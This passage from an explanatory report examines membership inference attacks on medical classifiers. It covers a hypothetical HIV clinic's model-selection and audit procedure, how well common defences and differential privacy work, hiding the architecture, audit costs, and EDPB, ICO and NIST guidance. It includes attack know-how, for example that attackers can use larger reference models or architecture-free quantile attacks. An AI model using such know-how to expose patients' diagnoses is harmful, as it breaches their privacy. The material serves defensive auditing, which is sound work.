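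The deniability argument does not work for data sets in which every member shares the sensitive fact. Jebreel and colleagues themselves give the example of a model trained on patients with HIV or cancer. Finding that someone's record is in such a data set reveals that they have the disease, even if the data set does not include every patient in the country. Deniability is also weaker when the attacker holds a person's X-ray or full set of blood results, since hardly anyone else has the same record.

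The four conditions also partly reflect what researchers chose to test. LiRA met the overfitting and reliability conditions on a CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy, but failed the competitiveness condition because the best published accuracy is 99.5%. A hospital may well deploy a network whose accuracy is far below the best published result. A determined attacker could also manage the computation when the target is small. Khalil and colleagues trained their DenseNet in 59 minutes, so 100 such reference models would take about four days on the same machine.

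Jebreel and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for a model trained on a broad sample of hospital patients, where membership reveals little, but weak for one trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, where membership can reveal a diagnosis.

### A selection procedure

Suppose that an HIV clinic has 20,000 chest X-rays from 10,000 patients and wants to share a network that detects pneumonia. Its team could proceed as follows:

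1. Fix the accuracy that doctors need and the most leakage the clinic will accept, before training anything.
2. Split the data by patient, so that all of one person's X-rays are either members or non-members. Take both groups from the same hospital, or the attack may only be detecting differences between hospitals.
3. Train networks of several sizes and designs, and tune the regularisation of each one separately.
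4. Save each network at several points in training, and pick the earliest version that reaches the required accuracy.
5. Attack each chosen version using reference models with the same design, training recipe and stopping point. Calculate an attack AUC for every record, and give each patient the score of their most exposed record.
6. If the leakage is above the limit, train again with differential privacy, with a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.
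7. Decide who may query the model and what it returns, then attack exactly what the clinic will release. This includes any compressed versions, since an attacker can combine them with the original.

If the clinic plans to publish the parameters, or to train jointly with other hospitals, it should also test model inversion or gradient inversion.

In this example, the clinic needs 85% accuracy and allows at most 10 patients to have an attack AUC of 0.95 or more. It tests a small CNN, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a ResNet-50 pretrained on public images. All the numbers in the table are hypothetical.

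| Network (hypothetical results) | Accuracy on new patients | Attack AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Patients with attack AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, most accurate version | 85% | 0.60 | 1.6% | 60 |
| ResNet-18, most accurate version | 89% | 0.66 | 4.0% | 210 |
| ResNet-18, stopped at 85% | 85% | 0.57 | 0.9% | 35 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, most accurate version | 92% | 0.61 | 2.0% | 90 |
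| Pretrained ResNet-50, stopped at 85% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.3% | 6 |

At equal accuracy, the small CNN leaks the most, because it needed all of its training to reach 85%. If the clinic compared only the most accurate version of each network, it would choose the small CNN as the safest. The example follows the pattern that Tan and colleagues found when they varied network width. Real networks may not follow it, so the clinic has to measure its own.

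The true positive rates can also be used to estimate how many of an attacker's accusations would be correct. If one in ten of the people an insurer asks about is a patient of the clinic, 82% of its accusations would be correct with the most accurate ResNet-18, 64% with the small CNN and 25% with the stopped ResNet-50. These are averages, so the six most exposed patients could still be at much greater risk.

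Removing those six patients and retraining may not solve the problem. Khalil and colleagues suggest this approach to protect exposed records, but *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* warns that such deletions often expose other records, a phenomenon earlier research named the privacy onion effect.

Suppose that fine-tuning with differential privacy gives the ResNet-50 83% accuracy at ε = 1 and 86% at ε = 2, while neither of the other networks reaches 75%. The clinic could then publish the ε = 2 version. At a 0.1% false positive rate, no attack could identify more than about 0.74% of the members of its training set. This limit is higher than the 0.3% measured on the stopped ResNet-50, but it holds for every patient and every attack, while 0.3% is the average result of one attack.

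If only the clinic's own doctors will use the network, the clinic might reasonably keep the 92% version without differential privacy and control access to it. That version correctly diagnoses six more patients per hundred than the ε = 2 version, which could matter more than a risk that requires an attacker inside the clinic.

### What ordinary measures achieve

Khalil and colleagues tested common defences on one fixed network, their small CIFAR-10 DenseNet, using loss and entropy thresholds as attacks. One defence, dropout, switches off a random share of units at each training step.

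| Measure | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Membership advantage | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 0.603 | 0.22 | 59 |
| Early stopping | 87.9% | 0.602 | 0.22 | 34 |
| Weight decay, 0.0005 | 91.5% | 0.571 | 0.19 | 60 |
| Weight decay, 0.001 | 89.6% | 0.581 | 0.21 | 59 |
| Weight decay, 0.005 | 59.7% | 0.501 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Weight decay, 0.0005, and 25% dropout | 91.8% | 0.560 | 0.15 | 60 |
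| Weight decay, 0.0005, and 50% dropout | 84.9% | 0.536 | 0.08 | 60 |
| Label smoothing | 86.5% | 0.673 | 0.37 | 59 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4.95 | 59.6% | 0.500 | 0.01 | 129 |

Mild weight decay with 25% dropout improved both privacy and accuracy. With 50% dropout, the attacker's advantage fell to about a third of its original value, but accuracy fell by 3 points. Label smoothing reduced both privacy and accuracy.

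Early stopping saved time but did not reduce leakage, because the network had learned 99.97% of its training pictures by the time it stopped. On the Purchase100 shopping data, where the same rule stopped training before serious overfitting, the attack AUC fell from 0.573 to 0.551 and test accuracy rose by 2 points. Stopping as soon as a network is accurate enough, as in the clinic's procedure, can end training much earlier than stopping when accuracy no longer improves.

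DP-SGD reduced the attacks to random guessing but lowered accuracy by 28 points. Strong weight decay had almost the same effect on attack success and accuracy, but it offers no guarantee against better attacks. These results probably overstate the accuracy lost to DP-SGD. De and colleagues' Wide ResNets reached about 69% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, a stricter privacy setting, so a better private training recipe should recover some of the lost accuracy.

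The best ordinary measure still left an attack AUC of 0.560. Many of the most exposed pictures had unusual details, such as a cat behind a red net, and the network relied on those details instead of the animal. Khalil and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting the network's outputs after training. They mixed each picture's scores with those of a typical member of its predicted class, most strongly for unusual pictures. This lowered the AUC from 0.560 to 0.538 without reducing accuracy. They did not test the method against LiRA, and it gives no protection against an attacker who has the parameters and can skip the adjustment.

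### Keeping the architecture secret

Keeping a network's design secret makes LiRA harder, but an attacker can get around this in several ways. Bertran and colleagues attacked six CNNs and Wide ResNets, using four reference models per attack whose design either matched the target's or differed from it. Small mismatches within a family weakened the attacks very little, but larger mismatches could weaken them a lot.

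LiRA weakens most when the reference models are simpler than the target, so an attacker who does not know the target's size can choose a large reference network. A developer therefore gains little by hiding that a network is small. Zhang, Pang and Mauw also found that a reference design matching the target's is not always the attacker's best choice.

Bertran and colleagues' quantile attack does not require knowing the target network's architecture. They used a pretrained ConvNeXt-Tiny to attack every image classifier they tested. The true positive rates in the table follow from the precision they report with equal numbers of members and non-members.

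| Target: ResNet-50 trained on | Quantile attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA with 8 matching reference models, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet | 27.7% | 7.8% |

On the large data set, the attacker who knew nothing about the architecture did better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the quantile attack did worse on the CIFAR data because it had only 25,000 pictures to learn from. Most hospital data sets are closer to CIFAR in size, so keeping the architecture secret might offer a hospital some protection against this attack. But a simple loss threshold also works without knowledge of the architecture, and publishing the parameters reveals the architecture. An auditor should therefore assume that the attacker knows it.

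### What an audit costs

A LiRA audit typically needs 50 to 100 reference models for each network, according to *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2026). Saving every reference model at several points in training lets a team test several stopping points with one set of models, but each combination of design and regularisation setting needs a new set. Comparing three designs with five settings each would require training 750 to 1,500 models.

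Cheaper tests can reduce the number of networks that need a full audit. The share of non-members that a loss threshold identifies at a 0.1% error rate, which predicted LiRA's success well across architectures, requires only the target's losses. For single records, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* gives a score that needs only the trained network. For a classifier with two labels, the score is

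(1 − q)/q × h/(1 − h)

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The leverage h, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a record pulls the final layer towards its own label, and it is high for records with unusual features. If two records both have q = 0.6, one with h = 0.01 scores 0.007 and one with h = 0.2 scores 0.17, about 25 times as high.

Calculating the scores was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 reference models in the comparison. The test measured what share of the 1% of records most exposed to LiRA appeared among the 5% with the highest scores. Random selection would find 5% of them.

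| Data and network | Found by the new score | Found by the loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | 63% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 37% | 24% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells), pretrained transformer | 90% | 74% |

The score worked best on the pretrained transformer, probably because it uses only the final layer, which was the only layer trained on the members. On the ResNet, it missed almost two thirds of the most exposed records. A hospital can therefore use the score to find patients who need protection, but a low score does not show that a patient is safe.

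Preen and Smith screen out risky settings before any training. They studied decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, which are common for tables of patient data, and found that the same settings tended to be the riskiest on different data sets. From 1,776 intensive care records they derived simple rules that predict whether a setting is among the fifth that leak most. On five other data sets the rules were right 89% to 97% of the time, compared with 80% for labelling every setting low risk, and they identified 78% to 98% of the riskiest settings. The riskiest settings typically allow deep trees, many trees, or branches that contain very few records.

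Avoiding them usually reduced performance only slightly. For random forests on one data set, it lowered the best diagnostic AUC by 0.005 and the attack AUC by 0.13. Preen and Smith also tested quick checks on trained models, such as whether any group of records that receives the same output is too small. Models that failed every check were almost always vulnerable to LiRA, but about half of the vulnerable models passed at least one check. A model that passes some or all of these checks therefore still needs a full audit.

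Nobody has shown that similar rules work for neural networks. Preen and Smith suggest depth, width and parameter count as possible inputs to such rules. The conflicting results on VGG networks and ResNets suggest that the rules would also need the training settings, especially the regularisation and when training stops.

Even a full audit may underestimate the risk. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies a very simple model that publishes the average of n records plus noise of relative size ρ. It proves that an attacker can need on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records to do about as well as one who knows the population exactly. With 10,000 records and ρ = 0.1, this is about a million, a hundred times the size of the training set, though about a hundred are enough if the attacker already knows how the features vary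 together. Existing attacks use about as many reference records as there are training records, so an attacker with far more data might do better than any current audit suggests. The proof does not cover neural networks.

### What regulators ask for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the authorities that enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) advised them not to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about any person in the training set, from the parameters or through queries. The authorities have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR continues to apply to a model that fails this test.

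The clinic's stopped ResNet-50 would probably fail if published, even with a low average attack AUC, because six patients remained highly exposed. The EDPB accepts that the conclusion may differ for a model that only employees can use, since fewer people can attack it and in fewer ways.

The opinion does not prescribe an architecture, a value of ε or a maximum attack success rate. It lists evidence that authorities may consider, including:

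- whether the developer limited the personal data in the training set;
- whether the developer used regularisation to reduce overfitting and, "crucially", effective privacy techniques such as differential privacy;
- tests against membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction;
- records of who ran the tests, how and with what results.

The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. Its April 2025 slides list the same attacks (EDPB, 2025).

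The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives more general advice. The security section of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (version 2.0, March 2023) rejects a "one-size-fits-all" approach. The checklist in the ICO's *Information security and integrity* recommends using secure training techniques, restricting access to the model's code and properties, and monitoring third parties who can use it. It also warns that more explainable models are at greater risk of membership inference and model inversion. Preen and Smith find that regulators such as the ICO recognise the risks but do not offer practical tools for testing models.

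*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines and classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. It is the March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as voluntary guidance. A textbook chapter that eCampusOntario adapted from NIST's taxonomy adds a useful caution for hospitals. Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction, but it does little to stop someone from copying a model or inferring general properties of its training data.

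Among these documents, the EDPB's opinion comes closest to a rule about size. It asks authorities to check whether the developer has documented the ratio of training data to parameters and analysed its effect. Preen and Smith describe a related rule that secure research facilities apply to regression models, which requires the number of records to exceed the number of parameters by at least 10. Almost any image classifier would fail this test, including a CNN with 0.3 million parameters trained on the clinic's 20,000 X-rays. The ratio also doesn't capture every difference in risk, since all nine versions of Khalil and colleagues' DenseNet had the same number of parameters and the same training data, yet the attack AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.67.
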